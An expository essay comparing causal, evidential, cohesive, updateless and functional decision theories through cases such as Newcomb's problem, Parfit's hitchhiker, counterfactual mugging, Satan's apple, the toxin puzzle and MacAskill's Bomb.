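The reply that the problem rewards irrationality works well when both boxes are transparent. Arntzenius calls people who take one box here insane, since they leave behind money they can see, and he denies that their winnings make them more rational. Followers of EDT need this reply as much as followers of CDT do. If they use it to explain why they win less when the boxes are transparent, they can't defend their choice when one box is opaque just by pointing to their winnings.

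Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, from 1984, has a similar structure, but nobody in it is trying to test anyone's reasoning. A man is stranded in the desert, and a driver who reads people well will take him to town only if she thinks he will pay her once they arrive. He cares only about his life and his money, has no cash until they reach town, and will never see her again. Suppose the fare is $1,000 and he values his survival at $1,000,000.

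In the desert, his best plan is to pay once he reaches town, which gives him a life worth $1,000,000 minus the $1,000 payment. Once he is in town, paying can't cause his rescue, and because he already knows he has been rescued, it gives him no further evidence of it. Followers of CDT and EDT therefore both keep the money, so a driver who never misjudges anyone leaves them in the desert, and each loses $999,000 in value. Paying can be the better plan even if the driver sometimes makes mistakes. If she judges correctly with probability *q*, payers can expect *q* × $999,000 and refusers (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000, so paying is better once *q* exceeds about 50.03 per cent.

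It is much less comfortable to say that the driver also rewards irrationality, because she wants her fare and carries people who will pay it. Anyone who extends credit without being able to enforce the debt has the same motive. The defender of CDT or EDT can still hold that it is useful to be disposed to pay and irrational to pay, but must then call a selfish man irrational for the reliability that got him out of the desert.

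In the counterfactual mugging, the person who pays gets nothing in return. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it expects that she would have paid on tails. With an unerring predictor, the two plans are worth:

- Pay on tails: ½ × 10,000 + ½ × (−100) = $4,950
- Refuse on tails: ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = $0

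Before the toss, EDT favours planning to pay. CDT also favours this if the agent's planning can still influence the prediction. If the predictor made its prediction before she began to plan, an agent who follows CDT treats her chance of the $10,000 as fixed, sees the $100 as a pure cost, and plans to refuse.

After tails, both refuse. The agent knows that the coin did not land heads, so paying can neither bring her the $10,000 nor make it more likely, and it leaves her $100 poorer. The shortfall of $4,950 is only an expected loss, calculated before the toss. Nearly everyone who follows the better plan in the transparent boxes case ends up rich, but half of the people who would pay the mugger end up $100 poorer than refusers whose coins also landed tails. The reply about rewarded irrationality applies here, since the predictor does pay people for being willing to hand over money for nothing.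 But the same policy can be described as accepting a very favourable bet and paying up when one loses, and then it doesn't look irrational.

Arntzenius designed another case to turn the one-boxers' taunt around. The Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of beating the Red Sox in each game, and the agent must bet on one team or the other. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells her whether she will win it. Without the announcements, the sums are simple:

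- Bet on the Yankees: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = $0.70
- Bet on the Red Sox: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−1) = −$0.70

The best plan is to bet on the Yankees every time, whatever the predictor announces. In Meacham's ten-game version, this plan has an expected gain of $7. An agent who uses CDT follows it, because the announcement has no effect on the game.

A follower of EDT abandons the plan whichever announcement she hears. If she is told she will win, she prefers winning $2 on the Red Sox to winning $1 on the Yankees, and if she is told she will lose, she prefers losing $1 on the Red Sox to losing $2 on the Yankees. She therefore always backs the Red Sox and expects to lose $7, which is $14 worse than the plan she would have approved before the series. She would pay up to $1.40 a game to avoid hearing the announcements.

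The figure for CDT depends on Arntzenius's assumption, made in a footnote, that the causal bettor has no beliefs about which bet he will place. Suppose he is sure he will back the Yankees and then hears that he will lose. He can infer that the Red Sox will win, so under CDT he should now back them. But if he becomes sure that he will back the Red Sox, the same announcement implies that the Yankees will win. A causal bettor who can predict his own bet would have no stable choice in those games.

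The payouts in this case depend only on the bets and the baseball, so nobody, including the predictor, rewards irrationality. Still, a follower of EDT can borrow part of Lewis's defence. Whether she is told that she will win or lose, she does better than she would have done with the same result on the other bet. Someone who bets on the Yankees is richer because he is usually told that he will win, while she is usually told that she will lose. If two-boxers can say that one-boxers had better options, she can say the same about him.

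### Choices that look wrong once made

CDT can also be unstable when the agent learns only what she is going to do. In Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus, a man knows that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death's appointment book was written weeks ago from very reliable predictions. If the man expects to be in Damascus, he thinks Death will be there, so Aleppo looks safer, and the reverse holds if he expects to be in Aleppo. EDT doesn't have this problem because it evaluates each option on the assumption that he chooses it, and dying in one city is as bad as dying in the other.

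Gibbard and Harper attributed the strangeness to the man's situation, not to CDT. Meacham agrees that the instability does little harm when the man chooses only once, since he will go to one city or the other anyway.

In Richter's 1986 version, the instability can harm the man because he chooses repeatedly over time. He starts halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from each, and decides at every step which way to go. Night falls in five hours, and if he is still in the desert then, Death's jackals will eat him, which is worse than meeting Death in town. He is also tired, hungry and thirsty.

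The best plan is to pick a city and walk straight there, and a follower of EDT does this. A follower of CDT sets off towards Aleppo, becomes more confident that he will end up there, concludes that Death is probably waiting there, and turns back. The same thing happens on the way to Damascus, and he keeps turning back until he has just enough time to reach the nearer city. He loses four hours that he could have spent in a tavern, even though he can foresee all of this.

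Meacham stipulates that after each step the man may involuntarily take further steps in a random direction, so being nearer to a city makes it more likely that he ends up there, whatever he expects to decide. Without this stipulation, it is unclear whether his confidence would rise as he walks towards Aleppo. If he knows that he will turn round, a few steps in that direction are little evidence of where he will end up. But if his confidence stayed the same, he would have no reason to turn round and would arrive in Aleppo. The four hours also don't reward somebody else's irrationality, since Death treats a man who walks straight to a city no better.

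Arntzenius, who defends a form of CDT, thinks that foreseeable regret of this kind is a real problem for the orthodox theory. He discusses Johnny, who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Johnny would gain 10 if he is not one and lose 100 if he is. He gives himself only a 1 per cent chance of being a psychopath, so pressing has an expected utility of 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9. But once he is sure that he will press, he should raise that chance to 90 per cent, because few other people would press such a button. Pressing is now worth 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89. (The article misprints this as −80.)

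Arntzenius proposes that Johnny should gradually shift his confidence towards the act that looks better, rather than jump to certainty about what he will do. After each shift, he should update his other beliefs and reconsider, until his confidence stops changing. Arntzenius admits that the result is odd, because the theory then specifies how confident Johnny should be that he will press, but no longer whether he should press.

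*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case where instability leads to a financial loss. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 into each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both think her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer has no random device that she can't predict.

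Whichever box he buys, the chance that it holds the money is only 0.25, so a purchase is worth 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −$0.25. The best plan is to buy nothing, and a follower of EDT buys nothing. A follower of CDT starts from his credences about a prediction that he can no longer affect. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be his credences that the seller predicted no purchase, box 1 and box 2. Box 1 is full if she predicted anything other than box 1, and likewise for box 2, so the chances that they are full add up to

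(*p*₀ + *p*₂) + (*p*₀ + *p*₁) = 1 + *p*₀

At least one box therefore has a chance of ½ or more of being full, so he expects to gain at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying it. He buys it and, as soon as he has paid, agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

In the second version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that for $0.20 she will cancel Tuesday's offer. He could decline both offers and lose nothing. But a follower of CDT knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday if the offer stands, and he treats that purchase as an event to forecast. He expects it to lose $0.25, so he pays $0.20 to prevent it, which makes his loss certain.

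Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the problem is Tuesday's choice, since someone who followed EDT on Monday and expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay. They also think that this inconsistency is harder to excuse than the earlier ones. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent would commit herself to one box before the prediction but takes two after it. With transparent boxes, a follower of EDT would commit to one box before seeing the money but takes two after seeing it. Here the prediction has already been made by Monday, and the buyer learns nothing relevant before Tuesday. His view changes only because CDT treats a present choice differently from a future one.

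The reply that the problem rewards irrationality does not help the buyer, because someone who declines goes home with only what he brought. A causal decision theorist can still argue that at least one box always contains $3, so a friend who could see inside would always recommend buying. But this buyer would need the friend to tell him which box to buy, whereas in Newcomb's problem the friend's advice is always to take both boxes.

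Being unpredictable would protect the buyer only if he were completely unpredictable. Suppose the seller is right just 51 per cent of the time and puts $2.02 in each box she expects him to leave. He values one of the boxes at ½ × $2.02 = $1.01 or more, so he buys it for $1. The seller expects to give back 0.49 × $2.02, or about $0.99. A secret coin toss would protect him in the original version, but CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin to choosing directly. The seller can also watch for a coin toss and empty both boxes if he uses one.

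One repair to CDT keeps two-boxing. A buyer who can't settle on one probability for what is in the boxes might consider several, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is. If he judges each option by the probabilities that make it look worst, he will buy neither box but will still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer's offer is strong evidence against orthodox CDT, but it doesn't prove that two-boxing is a mistake.

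### Infinitely many choices

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes Satan's apple, a problem that involves no prediction. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, so that he finishes in a finite time. She may eat whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, God expels her from the Garden of Eden.

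Meacham assigns the pieces values of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and gives expulsion a value of −10. If Eve takes only finitely many of the other pieces, taking any given piece gets her more apple and no penalty. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she will be expelled whether or not she takes this one, so she may as well have it. Taking each piece is therefore always better, provided that this choice neither influences her other choices nor gives her evidence about them.

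Followers of CDT and EDT accept every piece and end up with 1 − 10 = −9, nine units worse than refusing every piece. Eve would have done better still by taking only the first hundred pieces, which are together worth almost 1. There is no best plan, because she can improve any finite plan by adding a piece. If she resolves to stop after a million pieces, the next one will still look worth taking when she gets there.

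The problem arises because no single piece brings about the expulsion. A finite limit would remove the problem, because if God expelled her for taking a hundredth piece, she would see that she should refuse that piece.

Arntzenius and colleagues distinguish between choosing all the pieces at once and choosing them in turn. If Eve chooses all at once, Satan's argument is invalid. They compare the argument to reasoning about which outfit to choose from a finite wardrobe. If one pair of trousers goes better with everything than any other pair does, the best outfit must include it, because switching to that pair would improve any other outfit. This reasoning assumes there is a best outfit, but Eve has no best set of pieces.

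If Eve chooses in turn, can't bind herself and thinks that no choice affects the others, they accept that rationality requires her to take every piece. To make this easier to believe, they replace her with an infinite row of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect the others, so he can help Eve only by accepting his piece. An adviser who followed EDT and thought that the others were like him might refuse it, since his refusal would be evidence of theirs. Followers of EDT would then avoid taking every piece, so Meacham has to stipulate that Eve's choices give her no evidence about each other.

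*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes the problem as a discontinuity at infinity. Taking the first piece is worth ½, the first two ¾, the first three ⅞, and so on, approaching 1, but taking them all is worth −9. Agents in such cases can be exploited in much the same way as people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, although the agents' own preferences have no obvious defect. If that is right, a sure loss does not always reveal irrational preferences. A follower of CDT might hope to excuse the $0.20 he pays on Monday in the same way, but his loss takes only two decisions, so it does not depend on infinity.

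### Comparing CDT and EDT

The table shows how far step-by-step choice falls short of the best plan, assuming a perfect predictor or driver in the first four cases. Satan's apple has no best plan, so the comparison there is with refusing every piece.

| Problem | Best plan | CDT at the time | EDT at the time | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, opaque box | Take one box | Takes both | Takes one | CDT $999,000 |
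| Newcomb, transparent boxes | Take one box whatever is there | Takes both | Takes both | Each $999,000 |
| Hitchhiker | Pay in town | Would refuse | Would refuse | Each $999,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay on tails | Refuses | Refuses | Each $4,950 |
| Ten baseball games | Back the Yankees | Backs the Yankees | Backs the Red Sox | EDT $14 |
| Damascus and Aleppo on foot | Walk straight to one city | Dithers | Walks straight | CDT four hours |
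| Boxes at $1 each | Buy nothing | Buys one | Buys nothing | CDT $0.25 |
| Boxes with Monday's offer | Decline both offers | Pays to cancel | Declines both | CDT $0.20 |
| Satan's apple | Take finitely many pieces | Takes all | Takes all | Each nine units |

CDT has more losses of its own here, but we learn little from counting rows, because philosophers can invent as many cases as they like. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that any theory will do worse than a rival in a problem that pays people for using the rival. They give more weight to cases where an agent loses money she could have kept by walking away.

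By that standard, the baseball bets are less damaging to EDT than they look, because the bettor has to bet. If she could decline whenever the predictor told her she would lose, she would, and she would lose nothing. But followers of EDT also pay to avoid situations they could have handled for free, as when the agent in Schwarz's exercise pays not to see into the opaque box. This resembles the payment on Monday, except that Schwarz's agent still ends up much richer than she started, while the causal buyer ends up poorer. In 2015, Conitzer also found a sure loss for followers of EDT, in a case where the agent doesn't know what day it is.

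## Should one act as one would have bound oneself to act?

Agents who choose step by step would avoid many of their losses if they could bind themselves early enough. Eve would bind herself to take a finite number of pieces, the man in the desert would bind himself to walk to one city, and a follower of EDT would bind herself to back the Yankees before hearing any announcement. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne used this fact to defend standard decision theory, both CDT and EDT. They argued that Eve's expulsion reveals no fault in her decision theory, because rational agents who can't bind themselves can be exploited in some situations.

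Meacham generalized this defence into what he calls the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Elga pointed out to him that the principle needs a restriction. Suppose a rule told people to maximize expected utility if they can bind themselves and minimize it if they can't. Its bad results would arise only for people who can't bind themselves, but nobody would excuse the results on that ground. Meacham suggests limiting the principle to rules that depend only on the agent's current credences, utilities and available acts.

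### What the principle would excuse

Under the Binding Principle, EDT's losses on transparent boxes and on baseball would no longer count against it, because followers of EDT lose money there only when they can't bind themselves. CDT's loss to the predictor who acts before the agent's birth would still count. One-boxers could then ask again why two-boxers aren't rich, and two-boxers would have lost their two best replies. The four wasted hours in the desert would also no longer count against CDT.

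Another of CDT's losses would remain. Suppose that Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer first hears about the boxes on Monday, after the seller has made her prediction, and can bind himself then. Binding himself is a present choice, and he still expects one of the boxes to be worth more than its price, so he will bind himself to buy it.

Meacham rejects the principle, and his argument starts from an older defence of CDT. In Death in Damascus, the man regrets whichever city he picks. If he could toss a coin that Death couldn't foresee, he would have an even chance of surviving and no reason to change his mind. This would be a mixed act, in which a chance event picks among ordinary acts. A defender of CDT might say that the instability doesn't matter because it affects only agents who lack mixed acts.

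But a man with such a coin faces a different and much easier problem, because he has a chance device, the resolve to obey it, and an opponent who can't predict the outcome. Whether CDT works well for him is irrelevant to whether it works well for the man without the coin. Meacham adds that omniscience would be useful too, and nobody ignores a theory's bad results because they arise only for people who aren't omniscient. He thinks the same objection defeats the Binding Principle, because the fact that Eve would be all right if she could bind herself shows only that she would be all right in a different situation.

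Meacham does accept a weaker claim, based on the idea that "ought" implies "can". If no rule could avoid a bad result unless the agent can bind herself, then no rule can be faulted for failing to avoid it. This would help Arntzenius and colleagues only if every rule led Eve to disaster, and he constructs one that doesn't.

A defender of standard theory can reply that it is easy to find a rule that avoids any one disaster. A rule of refusing all fruit, for example, would also keep Eve in Eden. Such a rule shows that the disaster is avoidable, but not that a rational person would avoid it. Meacham's argument therefore depends heavily on the merits of his alternative. He concludes only that the losses are demerits of standard theory, and allows that it might still be the best theory overall.

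### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham's alternative requires an agent to perform the act she would initially have bound herself to perform. If CS is the proposition that she acts on a particular comprehensive strategy, with an act for every decision problem she could face, its cohesive expected utility is

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(wᵢ : CS) × iu(wᵢ)

The sum runs over the possible worlds wᵢ, *ic* stands for the agent's initial credences, and *iu* stands for her initial utilities. The colon means "if", which can be read evidentially or causally, so the rule has two versions. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value and performs the act it assigns to the problem she faces.

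Take the transparent boxes, with Meacham's conditions on who may play and a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time about anyone whose behaviour doesn't depend on what she sees. The agent first ranks her strategies by her initial credences, here on the evidential version:

- One box whatever she sees: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Both boxes whatever she sees: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000
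- Either strategy that depends on what she sees: at most 1,000, as before

The first strategy is best. She then looks at the boxes and follows it. Ninety-nine times in a hundred she finds the million and leaves the thousand behind. In the remaining case the box that could have held the million is empty, but the strategy still requires her to take only that box, so she gets nothing although she can see $1,000 she could have taken. The causal version gives the same result only if her following a strategy can influence the prediction. If the predictor acted before her birth, a causal agent would have bound herself to take both boxes, so the causal version requires her to take both.

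Such an agent can still act on what she learns. MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) raised the opposite worry about a related theory. Suppose someone's prior was that she prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but she has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. If she must do what is best by her prior, it seems that she has to eat the avocado. Abram Demski replied that a strategy can assign different sandwiches to different evidence. Even by her prior, eating whichever one she turns out to like ranks above eating avocado regardless. Meacham makes the same point about his own rule, which uses initial credences to rank strategies that can themselves depend on current credences.

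Several people asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by her initial credences when she now has better ones. He answers that if "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility by current credences, they are assuming that standard theory is correct. If it means following cohesive decision theory, the agent is already doing what is reasonable. He thinks the quality of its verdicts is what could justify the theory.

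He also offers a version that depends only on the agent's present state of mind:

CoEU₂(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) × Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) × u(wⱼ)

Here *cr* and *u* are her current credences and utilities, and cr(icᵢ) is her current credence that her initial credences were icᵢ. An agent can use this formula without remembering her initial credences, as long as she has an opinion about what they were. Neither version settles what "initial" should mean. Meacham prefers ur-priors to the beliefs a person actually had first, which raises the separate problem of what makes a prior authoritative.

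### The updateless version

Wei Dai had arrived at almost the same rule by thinking about programs. *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 13 August 2009, invites the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an artificial intelligence. The algorithm has its own source code S and a string X that contains all its memories and sensory data, and it must choose an output Y. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the later version, UDT 1.1, as a formula. For every mapping *f* from inputs to outputs, the algorithm computes

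EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where E runs over the ways things might go and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the algorithm implements *f*. It does this before taking any input into account. When X arrives, it returns whatever the best mapping assigns to X.

Apart from the notation, this is Meacham's formula with a mapping in place of a strategy. The theories differ in what makes the choice. Here it is an algorithm, which can run in several places, so if a predictor runs a copy, the choice of mapping also determines what the copy does. Meacham's agent is a person with credences, and her strategy is related to a prediction only as evidence about it or as a cause of it.

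Functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of Wei Dai's theory, makes the algorithm even more central. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) define it as the view that agents should consider which output of their decision function, rather than which physical act, would give the best outcome. MacAskill objects that most predictors don't run anyone's decision function. A predictor in Newcomb's problem might rely only on knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. FDT would then apparently recommend taking both boxes, although the usual reasons for taking one seem just as good. A follower of the evidential version of Meacham's rule could still take one box if she regarded her strategy as evidence about the prediction.

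MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about which algorithm a device runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when a familiar one doesn't. The two compute different things if the sign means the same in both countries, but the same thing if its meaning is reversed abroad. Demski concedes that such indeterminacy is a serious problem but thinks that other decision theories face it too. The basic form of cohesive decision theory avoids it because its formula doesn't refer to algorithms.

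### Plans made and plans one would have made

McClennen, Gauthier and the philosopher Michael Bratman also give plans a role that they don't have in standard theory. Meacham points out that their proposals require the agent to have actually made a plan or commitment, whereas his rule does not. This difference matters a great deal in the toxin puzzle.

In the original story, from *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983), a brain scanner checks at midnight whether the person intends to drink the toxin the next afternoon. Her son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests that she bind herself by signing a contract to give everything she owns to her least favourite political party unless she drinks. Her daughter, a lawyer, finds that the billionaire's terms exclude this. The person can then only try to form the intention by willpower, gritting her teeth and muttering that she will drink.

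Kavka thinks an agent can't form the intention to drink the toxin just by deciding to, because he takes an intention to be a disposition to act that rests on reasons for acting, not a command to oneself. The million-dollar prize gives her a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports wide, though not universal, agreement that an ordinary rational agent couldn't form the intention this way.

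Gauthier denies that the two sets of reasons differ in this way. He argues that if it is rational for her to intend to drink, it is rational for her to drink. *On the Rationalist*, a paper on his solution, replies that his argument does not rule out "rational irrationality", in which a person has good reason to form an intention that it would be irrational to carry out. McClennen's resolute chooser drinks because she resolved to. Bratman thinks that plans should normally be stable, but he allows a planner to drop a plan she would regret completing, and a woman who drank the toxin with the money already in the bank would regret it. In *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, Mele (1996) criticizes Gauthier and McClennen and critically examines Kavka's conclusions.

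A follower of cohesive decision theory compares the strategy of drinking, which brings a million dollars and a day of illness, with the strategy of not drinking, which brings neither, and she drinks. The daughter's discovery makes no difference, because the terms forbid only actual arrangements and the rule relies on a hypothetical one. She also has no trouble forming the intention, because she knows that her rule will require her to drink in the afternoon. By her own standards, she therefore has the reason to drink that Kavka found missing.

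In a variant of the toxin puzzle, the scanner examines the agent while she is asleep and has never heard of the toxin. She is paid if it finds that she would drink when told about the offer afterwards. She wakes up rich and learns why. A resolute chooser would not drink, because she has made no resolution to, but a cohesive agent would, because she would have bound herself to drink if she had thought of it. The hitchhiker who never considered the fare until he reached town is in a similar position. If people who had no chance to make a good plan should still get its benefits, a rule based only on actual plans is too narrow. On the other hand, hypothetical agreement usually binds people less than actual agreement, and Meacham's rule gives both the same force.

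Actual plans have an advantage in Satan's apple. Meacham notes that his rule permits Eve to stop at some point, while the views of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen can require her to stop if she planned to. No strategy is best, so Meacham's rule must permit any that comes close enough to the unreachable maximum. For each piece of apple, at least one permitted strategy includes taking it. Eve could therefore take every piece, each time following some permitted strategy, and still be expelled. To prevent this, she has to settle on one strategy and stick to it, which is very close to making a plan.

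### The bomb and the bar

MacAskill designed a case called Bomb to show what policies of this kind imply. An agent faces two open boxes and must take one. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her and put the bomb in the left box only if it predicted that she would take the right one. It erred only once in a trillion trillion cases. It left a note saying that it had predicted she would take the right box and had therefore put the bomb in the left. She is the last person in the universe and will never face a prediction again.

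CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. MacAskill argues that FDT recommends the left box and counts this against it. He appeals to a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain what state the world is in, and what each act would bring her, should choose the act that brings the most utility. (He adds that a similar principle would cover near-certainty, for readers who think nobody should be fully certain of such things.)

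Whether a policy-based theory really requires taking the left box depends on what the simulated agent sees, which *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* doesn't specify, as a reply to it points out. If she sees an empty left box, the best policy is to take the left box when it is empty and the right one when the left holds a bomb. The predictor will then expect "left" and almost always leave the left box empty, and an agent who does find a bomb there pays $100 and lives.

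*Bomb\**, a version in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), closes this gap. LessWrong is the online forum where Wei Dai published his theory. The predictor now forecasts what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. With MacAskill's $100 as the price of the right box, the two policies cost her:

- Take the left box on seeing a bomb: 10⁻²⁴ × the cost of burning to death
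- Take the right box on seeing a bomb: almost exactly $100

Taking the left box is the better policy unless she would rather lose $10²⁶ than burn. If she would give up only a smaller sum to avoid burning, an updateless agent or a follower of evidential cohesive decision theory takes the left box and dies. Someone who thinks that no sum of money could compensate for such a death would have chosen the other policy, but the same problem arises for her if death is replaced by some lesser harm. For example, a one-boxer who leaves $1,000 beside a box she can see is empty already violates Guaranteed Payoffs.

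Defenders can say that the agent had excellent odds and lost, like a gambler who can't complain once the dice have landed. The comparison is imperfect, because the gambler has nothing left to decide. The woman looking at the bomb could still avoid it by paying $100, and doing so now wouldn't harm her or anyone else.

Meacham's example of a drinker deciding whether to go to a bar raises a different difficulty. Suppose that an evening at the bar without drinking is worth 10 to her, an evening at home 5, and an evening of drinking −50. She thinks she is 80 per cent likely to drink if she goes. Under standard theory, going is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−50) = −38, so she should stay at home. Meacham's cohesive decision theory ranks strategies by what would happen if she followed them. The best strategy is to go and stay sober, which is worth 10, so the theory recommends going. Meacham acknowledges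 that this result is counterintuitive.

The drinker's policy would serve her well, but she probably won't carry it out, whereas the agent in Bomb is sure to carry out her policy and the problem is what it makes her do. An obvious repair is to rank only the strategies that the agent expects to follow. But unless the hitchhiker already accepts cohesive decision theory, he expects to keep the money once he reaches town, so this repair would also remove paying the driver from his list. The repair would have to exclude strategies that the agent would abandon because of craving but keep those she would abandon because she follows CDT, and Meacham doesn't make this distinction. McClennen's resolute chooser has less trouble here, because a person who expects to give in can hardly resolve in earnest to stay sober, and so may never adopt the plan of going to the bar.

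### Are policies and acts separate questions?

Perhaps CDT and its policy-based rivals don't disagree. MacAskill distinguishes a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. In chess, checkmate determines who wins, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will lose to one who follows rules of thumb about openings and the value of rooks. Similarly, CDT might be the correct standard for acts even if people do better by deliberating in some other way. On this view, advocates of FDT have mistaken an answer about what kind of agent to be for an answer about what to do.

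He suggests judging everything by its expected utility, a view he calls global expected utility theory. On this view, the right act, character, rule or disposition is whichever one maximizes expected utility. The causal version implies that defecting is the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma. It may also imply that the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, for instance if other people can recognize such a person and offer her more chances to cooperate. The disposition would then be rational and the resulting act irrational, as in the causal defence of a disposition to one-box.

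MacAskill thinks that the best decision procedure would look like none of the named theories, because nobody could run their calculations all day and because the best procedure depends on the world one lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, it would be better to follow something else. Anyone who claims that FDT "gets the most utility" therefore needs to say which agents and problems they mean, and from which moment they are judging. He also thinks that citing the classic cases begs the question, because each side has its own account of which act has the higher expected utility.

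*Functional Decision Theory*, a critical essay from June 2026, likewise treats FDT as the answer to a separate question, namely which act would make an agent expect to be richest if its algorithm's output had been settled at the start of time.

The "commitment theory" essay makes a similar separation but keeps more of the policy view. Everyone agrees that an agent should commit in advance to refusing a blackmailer who threatens only people he expects will pay. The essay generalizes this into a "great commitment", made once and as soon as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed oneself to. Decision theory then studies which choices are rational, while commitment theory studies how to make one's future self choose irrationally when that is useful. A person who has made the great commitment pays the driver, and takes the bomb, out of loyalty to her past self, and she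 needn't believe that she is changing the past or that dying is the rational choice.

The essay is too quick to call the great commitment tautologically good. A follower of CDT has reason to make it only for predictions she can still influence, as with son of CDT. If the predictor in Bomb made its forecast a century ago, promising today to take the left box cannot benefit her and might kill her. The essay answers that humans barely face this problem, because nobody has yet predicted them accurately enough for it to matter. That may be true of people, but Bomb stipulates a prediction that accurate.

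The essay's anonymous "commitment theorist" is also a persuasive device. Its author ultimately finds the framing inadequate and expects metaphysical questions to return. In the comments, Wei Dai objected that the framing gives up too much. Until someone rules out the simpler account that one should always do what is rational, he would not concede that people should force their future selves to be irrational.

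His objection shows a limit of every reconciliation of this kind. The woman in front of the boxes can accept one answer about which policy would have been best and another about which act is best now, but she can take only one box. On MacAskill's view, she should take the right-hand one, so his view agrees with CDT and EDT at the moment of action. Distinguishing the two questions explains why the two camps have talked past each other, but their advice to her still conflicts.

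### Putting a procedure into a problem

Demski thinks the reconciliation misdescribes what a decision problem is. In his reply to MacAskill, he proposed that a problem should always be stated with a well-specified way of predictably putting agents into it, which he called the construction. Bomb has a construction because the story includes the predictor's method and error rate. Demski therefore thinks he can evaluate agents by the chances the construction gives them, and not only from the moment they see the bomb.

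In early 2026 he developed this into a definition. A decision procedure takes a decision point (the agent's beliefs, desires and available acts at one moment) and returns an act. A decision problem takes a whole procedure and returns a world, which may depend partly on chance. It may run the procedure at several decision points, including some that a predictor only imagines. Philosophers who see their subject as giving good advice usually treat a single decision point as the entire problem, but someone designing an agent has to consider what will happen once the procedure is in place.

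The definition lets Demski ask whether a problem's description remains true of the agent facing it. His example is the smoking lesion, a standard objection to EDT. Smoking correlates with cancer, but only because a genetic lesion tends to cause both, so a smoker with the lesion runs no greater risk than a non-smoker with it. CDT recommends smoking to anyone who enjoys it. Suppose a woman who enjoys smoking follows CDT and knows that she does. She would smoke with or without the lesion, so her smoking is no sign that she has it. Either the published correlation fails among people like her or she has no reason to apply it to herself. Demski thinks it is unfair to give a decision procedure a false description of the problem and then blame the procedure for the result.

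He calls a problem calibrated for a procedure when the beliefs it supplies match what happens with that procedure in place, and he defines two ways in which they might match. The first, observation calibration, concerns what the agent sees. On receiving observation *o*, her credence in any proposition *x* must be

Cr(x) = P(x given o)

where P gives the actual chances in the problem when her procedure is running. The requirement lapses for observations that can't occur. The transparent boxes pass for everyone concerned. A follower of CDT nearly always sees an empty box and correctly believes that it is empty, while a dedicated one-boxer nearly always sees a million and correctly believes that it is there. *Bomb\** passes too. The left-taker meets a bomb once in a trillion trillion runs, and when she does, it is real.

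The second, subjective-state calibration, requires that whenever a state of belief occurs in a run, even inside a predictor's simulation, its credences match the chances given that it occurs. The usual description of the transparent boxes violates this requirement. To make its prediction, the predictor imagines an agent who is certain that she sees a million. If she would take both boxes, there is no million, so her certainty does not match the chances. To meet the requirement, the agent may believe only that she seems to see a full box and that she might be the imagined agent.

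This doubt changes what ordinary theories recommend. If the agent is imaginary, leaving the thousand behind causes the predictor to give the real agent a million. A follower of CDT who cares about what the real agent gets should therefore take one box if she thinks the chance that she is imaginary is more than about one in a thousand. She gets the same result as the updateless agent, but by acting on her current beliefs.

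Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems to cover more problems, including those in which a predictor imagines something that never happens. He then argues that if we also judge procedures by their average results over the whole problem, we don't need to ask separately which acts are rational. By that standard, one-boxers do better with transparent boxes, payers do better in the counterfactual mugging, and updateless decision theory is optimal.

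The conclusion follows from these premises, but it depends almost entirely on the premise about averages. Ranking procedures by their average result over a construction is the same as ranking policies by expected utility before any observation, which is how an updateless agent chooses. MacAskill would judge the woman's act by what it brings her given the bomb, and Demski's definitions give him no reason to judge it differently. Calibration can't settle the matter either. A follower of CDT who sees an empty box and takes both boxes has accurate beliefs about everything in front of her, so she passes the first test while still two-boxing. The second test favours agents who update, and Demski says he could come to regard the two as equally expressive.

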